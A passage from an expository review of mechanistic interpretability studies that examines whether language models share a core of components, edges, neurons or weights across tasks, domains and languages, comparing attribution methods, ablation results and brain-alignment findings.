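To find out what the heads do, Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts per task and recorded where each head attends just before the model answers. The head in layer 4 puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text and 10% on the body of the prompt. Such heads are common in language models, and researchers call them attention sinks. The head in layer 15 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, including 34% on the digits in sums, 47% on the names in the name task, and 47% on the words "true" and "false" in the logic task. The head in layer 9 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and in the multiple-choice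 tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about nine in ten heads do.

The layer-15 head seems to find the important words whatever the task is. Attention patterns are only suggestive evidence, though, because they show where a head gets its information but not what it passes on. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the core.

### Is an MLP block too large a unit?

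Two tasks could use completely different neurons among the thousands in one MLP block, and a study that treats the block as a single component would still count it as shared. Since MLP blocks are few and large, a method that ranks them above attention heads will find similar circuits for any two tasks.

In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap between circuits could arise entirely from a preference for MLP blocks over heads. Only 26 of the model's 234 components are MLP blocks, and the top 10% is a set of 24. Under EAP-IG, 93.5% of the components in the consensus circuits are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. The actual circuits share about 20 components and have two to four each of their own, so their index is lower, at about 0.76. The control also has a problem, because a random set from outside such a circuit cannot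 contain 20 or more MLP blocks when only a handful remain.

Smaller circuits give a fairer test. At K = 5%, the circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain about 11 components each, all of them MLP blocks. Two random sets of 11 from the 26 MLP blocks would have an index of about 0.27, while the average over the six tasks is roughly 0.5. Addition overlaps with the other tasks by only about 0.22, no more than chance. The average overlap therefore still exceeds chance, but the gap is much smaller than 0.56 against 0.05.

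A study of connections between components supports the same conclusion. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) asked whether models separate grammar from tasks that use language for something else, such as recalling facts or comparing numbers. They studied five tasks of each kind in five models with two to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Their units were edges, the paths from one component's output to the input of a later one. A component has many edges, and a circuit can include only some of them.

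Hanna and colleagues also scored units with EAP-IG, but they let the size of the circuit vary. For each task they kept the smallest number of top-ranked edges that preserved 85% of the model's performance, according to this measure:

faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the intact model's score, m_∅ is its score on corrupted input, and m_C is its score when only the circuit's edges carry values from the original input and all other edges carry values from the corrupted one. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 scores as well as the intact model.

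The resulting circuits were small, with between 0.7% and 3% of all edges on average. The median Jaccard index between tasks was only 0.11, though nearly all the overlaps were higher than chance. Yet every MLP block in the model appeared in every circuit. The edges shared by all circuits mostly ran between MLP blocks, and they occurred at all depths, not just in an early stage that prepares the input. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone".

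The finding that every block appears in every circuit is weaker than it seems, because a block counts as part of a circuit if even one of its edges does. When Hanna and colleagues excluded the backbone, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Most of what they excluded was therefore not common to all circuits, since two circuits that shared half or more of their edges would have an overlap of at least one third. The tasks evidently use the same MLP blocks but mostly connect them in different ways.

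The objection is therefore largely right. Two tasks that use the same MLP block don't necessarily share a computation, and most of the sharing disappears when the units are edges or neurons. This doesn't make the blocks interchangeable, since only 14 of the 28 are in all six Llama circuits.

Finer units also reveal differences related to the task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared edge circuits for ten tasks in five models. Sums in digits and similar sums in words gave similar circuits. But an expression like "2 * 1 + 3" gave different circuits when the model had to calculate the result and when it had to spell the expression out. The circuit seems to depend more on what the model has to do with the text than on the text itself.

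Overlap alone can also understate what two tasks share. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness, the fraction of the model's performance that it recovers. The median was 0.11 between two grammar tasks and 0.14 between two of the others, but only 0.01 to 0.05 across the two groups. The effect is small, but grammar circuits can work slightly better on each other's tasks than on the rest, even though they overlap little more with each other than with the other circuits. The two groups separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components and with single numbers in each component's output.

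### Two methods, two circuits for the same task

The circuits favor MLP blocks partly because of the attribution method. EAP-IG and RelP both estimate how much a component contributes to the right answer, but their component circuits for the same task in the same model have a mean Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56, so the choice of method affects the circuit more than the choice of task does.

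EAP-IG and RelP also rank components differently, with a mean correlation of 0.36 between their scores on the same example. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG selects almost only MLP blocks, while attention heads make up between 38% and 81% of the components in RelP's circuits. At the neuron level, the overlap between the two methods is 0.16.

An index of 0.23 is still well above chance, and both methods show that components are more consistent and neurons more specific. But the list of components changes with the method. The 17 in Llama-3.2-3B come from EAP-IG alone, and a different method would probably give a different list. A core that two methods both select would be better evidence, even if it were much smaller.

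*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the model and on the whole procedure for finding it, including the sample of inputs and the threshold for selection. This helps to explain why studies of similar questions disagree. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-12B, circuits for different tasks of judging text share about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of the same task's data overlap at least as much, so sampling noise doesn't create the shared part. By contrast, *Weight Patching* (2026) applies its own method to six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion weights, and finds that only a negligible fraction of heads and neurons serve all or most of the tasks. The two studies also use different models and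 tasks, so the method may not be the only reason their results differ. Neither result can settle whether language models in general have a shared core.

### A strict core can vanish while the mechanism stays the same

The last choice is how many examples' or tasks' circuits a unit must appear in to count as shared. For components under EAP-IG, mean reuse is 60.8% if a unit must appear in 85% of the examples' circuits and 38.5% if it must appear in all of them. Under RelP, the overlap between tasks falls from about 0.38 at P = 50% to almost zero at P = 100%.

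Requiring every example to agree is too strict because circuits are not exact. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG circuits change when the data is resampled from the same source and when the prompts are rephrased. Units can therefore drop out of an intersection for reasons unrelated to the task. Yang and colleagues found a milder effect in attention heads, with 73% of a task's heads common to two styles of prompt.

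Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much damage this can do. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. The task requires the same computation for rare and common words. The researchers drew three fresh samples for each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) in each of five Pythia models, which are open research models from EleutherAI with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. This gave a total of 75 circuits.

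Their main method, ACDC, goes through the model's edges one by one. It replaces each edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, and discards the edge if the model's output hardly changes. The remaining edges are the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested how much of the full circuit's accuracy remained with only the edges that appeared in the circuits of all five conditions. They also added the edges found in only one condition to see whether these helped that condition more than the others.

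| Model | Share of circuit edges common to all five conditions | Accuracy these edges keep | Benefit of one condition's edges to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

The last column gives the improvement in other conditions as a percentage of the improvement in the edges' own condition. Edges that seem to be specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones. This rules out the interpretation, suggested by the first two columns, that larger models process rare and common words in increasingly different ways.

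Relaxing the threshold to include edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions brings accuracy back to nearly that of the full circuit. In every model above 70 million weights, these edges close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Pythia-1.4B therefore has a shared core that is enough for nearly full accuracy, but the strict intersection keeps only a fragment of it.

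In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recur in all three runs on different samples from the same frequency band. Yet circuits from different samples work about equally well on each other's data, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. This is probably because the models have several routes for the same information. If so, once ACDC removes one route, another becomes essential, and small differences in the data determine which one remains. Larger models probably have more spare routes, which would explain why their strict cores perform worse.

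The tests can detect real specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model must copy a token from the prompt, and after the other it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table it has memorised. In six of these models, removing attention heads impaired only the copying and removing MLP blocks impaired only the memorised answers, so the two rules relied on different parts. The same procedure then found circuits that overlapped by only 0.21 between rules, against 0.79 between repeated runs of one rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

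The result also held on a second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". The majority core recovered an average of 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy, depending on the model, while the strict intersection again did much worse. All this evidence comes from one family of fairly small models and from changes in word frequency, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

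In general, a strict core shrinks as a study adds tasks, even if the model doesn't change, because the method sometimes misses essential units. Suppose a unit is essential for every task, but the method finds it only 80% of the time. With five independent circuits, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of appearing in all of them and a 94% chance of appearing in at least three. With 46 tasks, its chance of appearing in every circuit is below one in ten thousand.

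A simple majority is an imperfect substitute when the circuits come from different tasks, because it admits a unit that two of the five tasks don't use. It is safer to repeat the measurement within each task, keep the units that a majority of runs select, and then find the units that all tasks share. With five runs per task, the unit in this example would survive the comparison of five tasks 74% of the time, instead of 33%. Li and Subramani's core of 17 is partly protected, since their consensus circuits at P = 50% already take a majority over examples. But they kept only the units found in all six tasks, so the list may still be too short.

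The size of the units matters here too. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core alone gets only about 12% of the answers right. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing edges of the same components, including those ACDC had discarded, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points.

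## Forty-six tasks in four domains: neurons shared within a domain

In Li and Subramani's study, the neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except between the easy and hard science questions. This exception suggests that tasks of the same kind may share neurons with each other but not with other tasks. Six tasks are too few to test this, but Han and colleagues used 46 and found the pattern in all six of their models. The models come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and have 24 to 123 billion weights.

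Eight of the tasks test language, such as whether the model continues "The keys on the table" with "are" rather than "is". Twenty test formal reasoning: nine are arithmetic, four are logic, and seven involve computer code or ordering numbers. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an iron chain floats or sinks, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. A task counted for a model only if it solved both versions of at least 60% of the problems, compared with 25% for guessing. The larger Qwen model met this threshold on all 46 tasks and OLMo on 35.

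### From one pair of sums to a list of neurons

Every problem comes in two versions that differ in one detail and have different answers. One pair is 86 + 15, which makes 101, and 86 + 16, which makes 102. The method, attribution patching, has five steps:

1. Run the model on 86 + 15 and record the activation of every neuron at the last token before the answer.
2. Do the same for 86 + 16.
3. Compute how fast the lead of "101" over "102" (the difference between their logits) changes with each neuron's activation. This is the gradient.
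4. Score each neuron: score = (activation on 86 + 15 − activation on 86 + 16) × gradient.
5. Add up the scores over all the pairs in the task, usually about 1,000, and keep the top 0.1% of neurons.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the first sum and 0.5 on the second, and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3, which is the estimated drop in the lead of "101" from replacing its first activation with its second. If a neuron reacts strongly to the change from 15 to 16 but has no effect on the answer, its gradient is zero and so is its score. The final list has 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

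The ablation uses the same kind of swap. To test whether the neurons for addition also matter for subtraction, Han and colleagues run the model on 132 − 129 but give those neurons the values they would have on 130 − 129. If the model relies on those neurons, it may answer 1 instead of 3. The researchers did this for all pairs of different tasks, but they never tested a task by swapping the values of its own neurons.

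### Overlap and damage in each domain

The lists for two tasks in the same domain have a mean Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Swapping the neurons of another task lowers a task's accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks are in the same domain and 2.5 points if they are in different domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost by the domain's other tasks | Points lost by tasks in other domains |
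|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the averages because its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the overlap within domains would be 11.4% and the loss 19.1 points. Some of the formal tasks are also nearly the same, such as adding numbers written as digits and adding numbers written as words.

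Language is the domain most clearly separated from the others, and social reasoning is the least. Swapping the neurons of social tasks does little damage even to other social tasks, and the effect is not significantly different from the effect on other domains (p = 0.07). Swapping the neurons of other domains lowers scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop caused by swapping the neurons of social tasks.

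Even within a domain, tasks share only some of their neurons. A Jaccard index of 12.9% means that if two tasks have equally long lists of selected neurons, about 23% of the neurons on one list are also on the other.

The overlap between domains is small, but it is sixty times the 0.05% expected by chance. Han and colleagues label a neuron "Shared" if they select it for at least two domains, and they plot these neurons by layer without giving a total. The neurons in a core that serves all 46 tasks would have to be on every task's list. A language task and a task from another domain share about 2% of their lists (an index of 1.0%), so the core could have at most about 26 neurons in the smallest model and 50 in the largest, out of one to three million. It would also have to be in the middle and late layers, because only language neurons appear in the early ones.

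To see whether the domains emerge without labels, Han and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on neuron overlap. The groups matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers fixed the number of groups in advance, so the result does not show that the tasks naturally form four groups.

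The results are also similar across models. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two models' overlap tables is 0.70, so if one pair of tasks overlaps more than another pair in one model, the same is true in a second model about 85% of the time. For the ablation results, the correlation is 0.59.

The swap makes the neurons seem more essential than they are, because it adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping neurons within a domain lowered scores on formal tasks by 32.9 points, but setting the same neurons to zero lowered them by only 6.2. On physical tasks, the drop was 14.9 points with swapping and 3.7 with zeroing. Zeroing still showed a difference between the domains, but the model kept most of its ability.

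To see the effect on ordinary text, the researchers zeroed a much larger set of neurons, the top 5% for a domain. They then asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. With the language neurons zeroed, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When the physical-reasoning neurons were zeroed instead, its sentences were grammatical but its conclusions were wrong. This is only one question, but it shows the kind of damage that the accuracy figures summarise.

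### GPT-2 and the wording of the prompts

Tasks in the same domain might share neurons just because their prompts are similar. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings.

As a check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small. It solves 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, because it usually ranks the same answer higher for both versions. The overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between them, but mostly because of the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant.

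The result shows that the prompts and the method do not produce the same four groups in every model. It is weaker evidence that the groups reflect reasoning. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, so its top 0.1% is a list of only 37, which is short enough to be very noisy. A method based on the difference between two versions of a prompt also has little signal when the model barely distinguishes them. A better comparison would be a large model that understands the prompts but cannot solve the problems.

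The other check compares neuron overlap with four measures of prompt similarity. Clustering the tasks by these measures gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39 at best. When wording was equally similar, two tasks from the same domain overlapped more than two from different domains. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations for three of the measures, but only 0.14 for SBERT, a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. So shared vocabulary does not explain the grouping by domain, but similar meaning may explain a good part of it.

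None of these measures takes the answers into account. A neuron that raises the score of "101" would help with any sum, product or computer program whose result is 101, even if the calculations had nothing in common. Some of the overlap in formal reasoning may therefore come from neurons that help write the answer rather than work it out.

### Does the pattern mirror the human brain?

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation as the brain. They chose the tasks to fit four brain networks, one for each domain. The clustering could have failed, so it is evidence that the models reflect these distinctions. But separate groups are much easier to find when the tasks come from four distinct areas and few lie in between. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

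The models match the brain best on language. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning...* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) studied two people with severe damage to the language areas of the brain. Both scored at or near chance on grammar tests, yet they solved logic problems about as well as healthy people. One worked out 39 of 40 rules for transforming lists of numbers. Similarly, ablating language neurons in the models hardly affects reasoning.

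The same study gives a reason to doubt that the formal domain corresponds, as it is supposed to, to the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active during many difficult tasks. Working out the number rules activated this network more than applying them did. But hard syllogisms did not activate it more than easy ones, and instead activated a separate set of areas. Han and colleagues put syllogisms in the same domain as arithmetic. If the models mirror the brain, the two should form separate groups, so a clustering that puts them together is evidence against the analogy.

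The brain and model results are easier to reconcile for physical reasoning. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2025) scanned people while they judged which way a tower of blocks would fall (*Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*). The areas involved overlapped with the multiple-demand network but had a distinguishable pattern of activity, and they did not overlap with the language network. In the models, physical tasks likewise overlap most with other domains.

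The brain also has a core shared across domains, which the division into four domains obscures. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) compared brain activity in 449 people during tests of working memory, reasoning about shapes, and arithmetic. Ten areas in each hemisphere formed a core, part of the multiple-demand network, that was strongly active in all three tests and had only modest preferences among them. In the models, the neurons for formal reasoning do not have such a general role, since swapping them lowers scores in other domains by only 3 points.

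Other methods lead to different conclusions. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* finds no highly localised specialisation, and compares the distribution of skills to that in the brains of birds and small mammals. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed a technique from brain imaging. They looked for social units by comparing activity on stories about false beliefs with activity on stories about outdated photographs, and for mathematical units by comparing activity on hard and easy sums. They zeroed the top 1% of each in 11 language models. On all three tests of social reasoning, removing the mathematical units did more damage than removing the social ones.

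This conflicts with a separate social domain, though the conflict may come from the method Jamaa and colleagues used. They tested only 20 stories and ranked units by activity, which does not measure influence on the answer. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did more damage than removing the most active ones. Their units were also numbers in the output of whole layers rather than MLP neurons. Still, Han and colleagues' evidence is weakest for social reasoning.

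### A wider cut-off brings the domains closer together

If the models have a broad core of moderately important neurons, a cut-off at 0.1% could miss it. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with other cut-offs. The last column gives the overlap of random lists, calculated as p / (2 − p).

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Expected by chance |
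|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

At 5%, a task shares almost as many neurons with tasks in other domains as with tasks in its own. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance alone would produce an overlap of only 2.6% here, and the observed overlap is 10.2%. Chance therefore doesn't explain most of the overlap between domains. The overlap could come from a core of neurons shared by many tasks or from different neurons for each pair of tasks, and averages over pairs can't distinguish the two.

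The ablation results change in a similar way. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating 5% of neurons instead of 0.1% raised the loss within a domain from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the loss in other domains from 2.0 to 16.6. The ratio of the two fell from 9.0 to 2.6, but the gap grew from 16 to 26 points. So the additional neurons have some domain-specific effect and a large general one. Part of the 16.6 points may come from disturbing 88,000 neurons at once. A comparison with random neurons would show whether it does.

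Neurons that are equally active on both versions of a problem score zero, so no cut-off can recover them. If a core keeps the model working in general, many of its neurons may be like this, so finding the core requires a different score.

### Legal reasoning: the units common to seven tasks

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) used such a score in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They multiplied each unit's activation by its gradient without subtracting the activation on a second version of the problem, so a unit that is equally active on every prompt can rank high. They scored the individual numbers in attention heads' queries, keys and values as well as MLP neurons, and zeroed the top 0.5% for each task.

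Three of the seven tasks are multiple-choice tests of Chinese, American and Swiss law. The others are mathematical word problems, medical exam questions, everyday physics, and translation. In nearly every case, zeroing a task's own units brought its score close to zero, while zeroing random units had a much smaller effect.

Zeroing the units selected for one task affected the other tasks differently across models. In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, performance on the other tasks mostly held up. In the two Qwen3 models, it collapsed on nearly all of them. It mostly collapsed in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B too, although zeroing the units for the mathematical problems harmed performance only on those problems.

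Onami and colleagues then excluded the units that appeared on all seven lists and repeated the ablation with the rest of each list. This time, the damage was largely confined to the task whose list was used, in all seven models.

| Model | Units per task | Common to all seven tasks | Common units as a share of each list | Other tasks survive before the common units come off the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
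| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% | Mostly |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% | Mostly |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% | Mostly |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% | For two of the seven lists |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% | For one of the seven lists |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% | No |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% | No |

If the lists were random, the expected number of units common to all seven would be less than one in a billion. By this measurement, every model except GPT-OSS-20B therefore has a shared core, far larger than any that the lists of Han and colleagues could contain.

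The legal tasks also give some evidence that tasks in the same domain share units. In five of the models, their lists overlap more with each other than with most other lists, although the questions concern different legal systems and are partly in different languages. In the three models where removing one task's units mostly spared other tasks, removing those for one legal task also tended to harm the other two, though the effect was weak. But in four models, the legal lists also overlap substantially with those for medicine and everyday physics. All five of these tasks are multiple-choice, while the mathematical problems and translations require a written answer, so the format may explain as much of the overlap as the subject does.

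### What the difference between families means

Gemma-3-12B has four times as many common units as Qwen3-8B, so the number of these units does not explain the difference between the models. To tell whether Qwen depends on a general core and Gemma does not, we need to compare how much damage removing the common units does to each model.

When Onami and colleagues zeroed the units on one task's list in Gemma-3-12B, they also zeroed the 1,310 units common to all seven lists, yet performance on the other tasks mostly held up. These common units rank in the top 0.5% for every task, but the model can evidently do most tasks without them. Either the scores overestimate their importance or other units can take over.

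The same reasoning applies to Llama-3.1-8B. Its list for the mathematical problems includes all 2,055 common units, and zeroing this list did not harm the other tasks, so losing the common units cannot be enough to break those tasks. But the other lists stopped causing general damage once the common units were removed from them, so the common units must contribute to it. The damage probably comes from losing them together with other units that several tasks need but the mathematical problems do not. Zeroing the common units alone would test this directly.

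Two of the three models that seem specialised also have very low baseline scores. The intact Gemma-4-E4B scores 0.8% on the everyday-physics questions and GPT-OSS-20B scores 11%, although each question has two options and guessing would give 50%. These models must often have failed to answer in the required form. They have little accuracy to lose on such tasks, so removing another task's units can hardly lower their scores. GPT-OSS-20B's physics score even rose to 23% when the units selected for the physics questions were removed.

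These failures also make the lists less reliable, because the score measures support for a right answer that the model rarely gives. In GPT-OSS-20B, the list for everyday physics shares almost no units with the others, which alone could explain why no unit is common to all seven. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP block into parallel sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Although the model is more than twice as large as Llama, its list has less than a quarter as many units, so the count probably leaves out most of the neurons inside these sub-networks. Gemma-3-12B is therefore the only good example of a model whose lists are specific from the start.

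The cut-off partly explains the contrast between Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3. When Onami and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of units, nearly all tasks collapsed in every model, including Gemma. With the top 0.3%, some lists became task-specific in Qwen as well, such as the one for everyday physics. The families may therefore differ in how many high-ranking units they can lose before they stop working, rather than in whether they have task-specific units.

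The location of the units may also matter. In the Gemma models, they are mostly in the middle MLP blocks. In Llama and Olmo, they are concentrated in the queries and keys of attention heads in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In Qwen, they are spread over MLP blocks, queries and keys at all depths. Zeroing queries and keys changes where a head attends, which could disrupt many tasks at once. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the top units in GPT-OSS-20B are also mostly queries and keys.

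The results of Han and colleagues are another reason to doubt that the difference is a fixed property of the families. Their Qwen, Llama and OLMo models all showed domain-specific damage without any removal of common neurons. OLMo-2-32B was the most specialised of the six, with a loss within domains 12.3 times the loss between them, but the related Olmo-3-7B is among the models where most lists caused general damage. The models differ in size and version, but the scores also differ. Subtracting a second version of each problem removes much of what all tasks have in common before the lists are made.

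## Parts shared between languages and parts used by one language

Two tasks usually differ in both subject matter and what the model has to do, so it is hard to tell why they use different neurons. Researchers can keep the content the same when they compare languages, for example by asking a model one question in ten languages and seeing which neurons are active each time.

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind, mainly on BLOOMZ-7B, an open multilingual model with seven billion weights. The three tasks were to judge whether one statement follows from another (XNLI), to name a country's capital, and to read a made-up fact in one language and answer a question about it in another.

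The researchers counted an MLP neuron as active if its activation was above zero at the last token of the prompt. For each question, they sorted the neurons into four classes:

- All-shared neurons are active in every language.
- Partial-shared neurons are active in at least two languages but not all.
- Specific neurons are active in exactly one language.
- Non-activated neurons are active in none.

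On XNLI, 9.85% of neurons were active in all ten languages (all-shared), 10.30% in several but not all (partial-shared), 3.12% in only one (specific) and 76.73% in none (non-activated). If each language activated a random fifth of the neurons, practically none would be active in all ten, so chance can't explain the all-shared figure.

The proportions depend on the task. Naming capitals involved fewer all-shared neurons and more partial-shared and specific ones than the other two tasks. The prompts may contribute to this difference, since the measurement uses only the last token. The English templates for the other two tasks end in a question mark and a colon, which look much the same in many languages, while the template for capitals ends in the word "is".

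Almost no neuron stayed in the same class for every question in a task, so the all-shared neurons are not one fixed set. But this test is strict, because changing class on just one of the 348 questions about capitals is enough to rule a neuron out. There could still be a core of neurons that keep the same class on most questions.

### Removing the all-shared neurons

Wang and colleagues then set each class of neuron to zero. The table gives BLOOMZ-7B's accuracy on XNLI in three of the languages.

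| Neurons set to zero | Share of all neurons | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Partial-shared | 10.30% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Specific | 3.12% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Non-activated | 76.73% | 36.6 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 | 50.4 |
| Random | 75% | 36.0 | 28.7 | 32.9 |

The German score fell from 41.8 to 3.5, a loss of 91.6% and the largest the paper highlights. No random set exactly matched the size of the all-shared set, but removing a random 15% of neurons, a larger set, did almost no harm, so the number of neurons removed doesn't explain the damage.

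The all-shared neurons' high activity might explain some of the effect of removing them. From the proportions above, they must make up at least half of the neurons active on an average prompt, whereas a random 15% of neurons would include only about 15% of the active ones. They also have the highest average contribution to the output of their MLP blocks. A better control would remove equally active neurons that the languages do not share.

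XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. A score of 3.5% means that the model had mostly stopped giving any of the three. The all-shared neurons are clearly important, but the test does not show that they do the reasoning. They may just be necessary for producing any valid answer.

The control also fails in part of the third task. When the made-up fact was in English and the question in Russian, removing the all-shared neurons lowered accuracy from 30.6% to 1.9%, but removing a random 5% of neurons lowered it to 0.8%. For questions in English, the contrast was as clear as on XNLI, with accuracy at 11.0% after removing the all-shared neurons and 94.8% after removing a random 15%.

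The XNLI result also holds in a second model, LLaMA2-7B-chat. The all-shared class is larger in this model, at 22% of neurons. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy in German from 47.6% to 3.6%, while removing a random 25% of neurons lowered it to 42.4%.

### A core of weights and its match to brain recordings

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for a core among individual weights instead of neurons. They used six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, two each from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French, separately for each language, and scored every weight θ:

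importance for a language = |θ| × Σ |∂loss/∂θ|

The sum runs over the training steps. A weight scores high if it is large and if small changes to it would often have affected the model's predictions.

The core is the top 1% of weights by the sum of the three scores, so it can include weights that matter for only one language. For example, a weight with scores of 9, 0 and 0 would rank above one with scores of 2, 2 and 2.

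Cui and colleagues built the language-specific sets by converting each weight's score for a language to a rank between 0 and 1, then subtracting the higher of its ranks for the other two languages. A weight ranked 0.95 for French, 0.60 for English and 0.40 for Chinese gets 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 for French. The top 1% of weights by this difference form the French set. All the sets take 1% from each layer and each type of weight matrix, so each set contains tens of millions of weights.

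Zeroing the core raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave every token in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability would do much better, with a perplexity of about 150,000. The model's internal representations of English, Chinese and French words had formed separate clusters, but these mostly merged after the core was zeroed. Removing a language-specific set did less damage and left the clusters separate.

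The researchers then compared the models with brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). For each point in the brain, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the signal from the model's last-layer activations for the words being heard. They fitted it on eight of the nine recordings and scored it by the correlation between the predicted and actual signal on the ninth.

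Removing the core lowered this correlation by an average of 60.32%. Removing a language-specific set had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language. Removing the English or French set also had a larger effect for speakers of the other language than for Chinese speakers.

The second result is more informative than the first, because a model that can no longer predict text should also be worse at predicting brain activity, whatever the removed weights did. Cui and colleagues raise this objection. Removing random weights did less harm to the match with the brain, but they acknowledge that this does not fully answer it. They propose removing other weights until the model is equally bad at predicting text, and then comparing how well the two models match the brain.

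Removing a language-specific set of weights leaves the model working, so general damage is a less likely explanation for those results. However, the researchers chose the English weights using *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and the French weights using *L'Étranger* and *Les Misérables*, so the content differed as well as the language. Some "French" weights may have more to do with these books than with French.

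Cui and colleagues use "core" as an operational label for weights that matter for all three languages in this kind of training. They warn that it does not imply that the model has a single language-neutral procedure. Similarly, a "language-specific" weight matters more for one language, but other languages may use it too.

Suppressing units slightly can be more informative than suppressing them so strongly that the model stops working. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies 503 features of Llama-3.2-1B, out of about two million, that several languages share. Partly suppressing the features common to all 15 languages tested raised perplexity by similar amounts in each language, as expected if the languages depend on them equally.

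### Larger models and newer models

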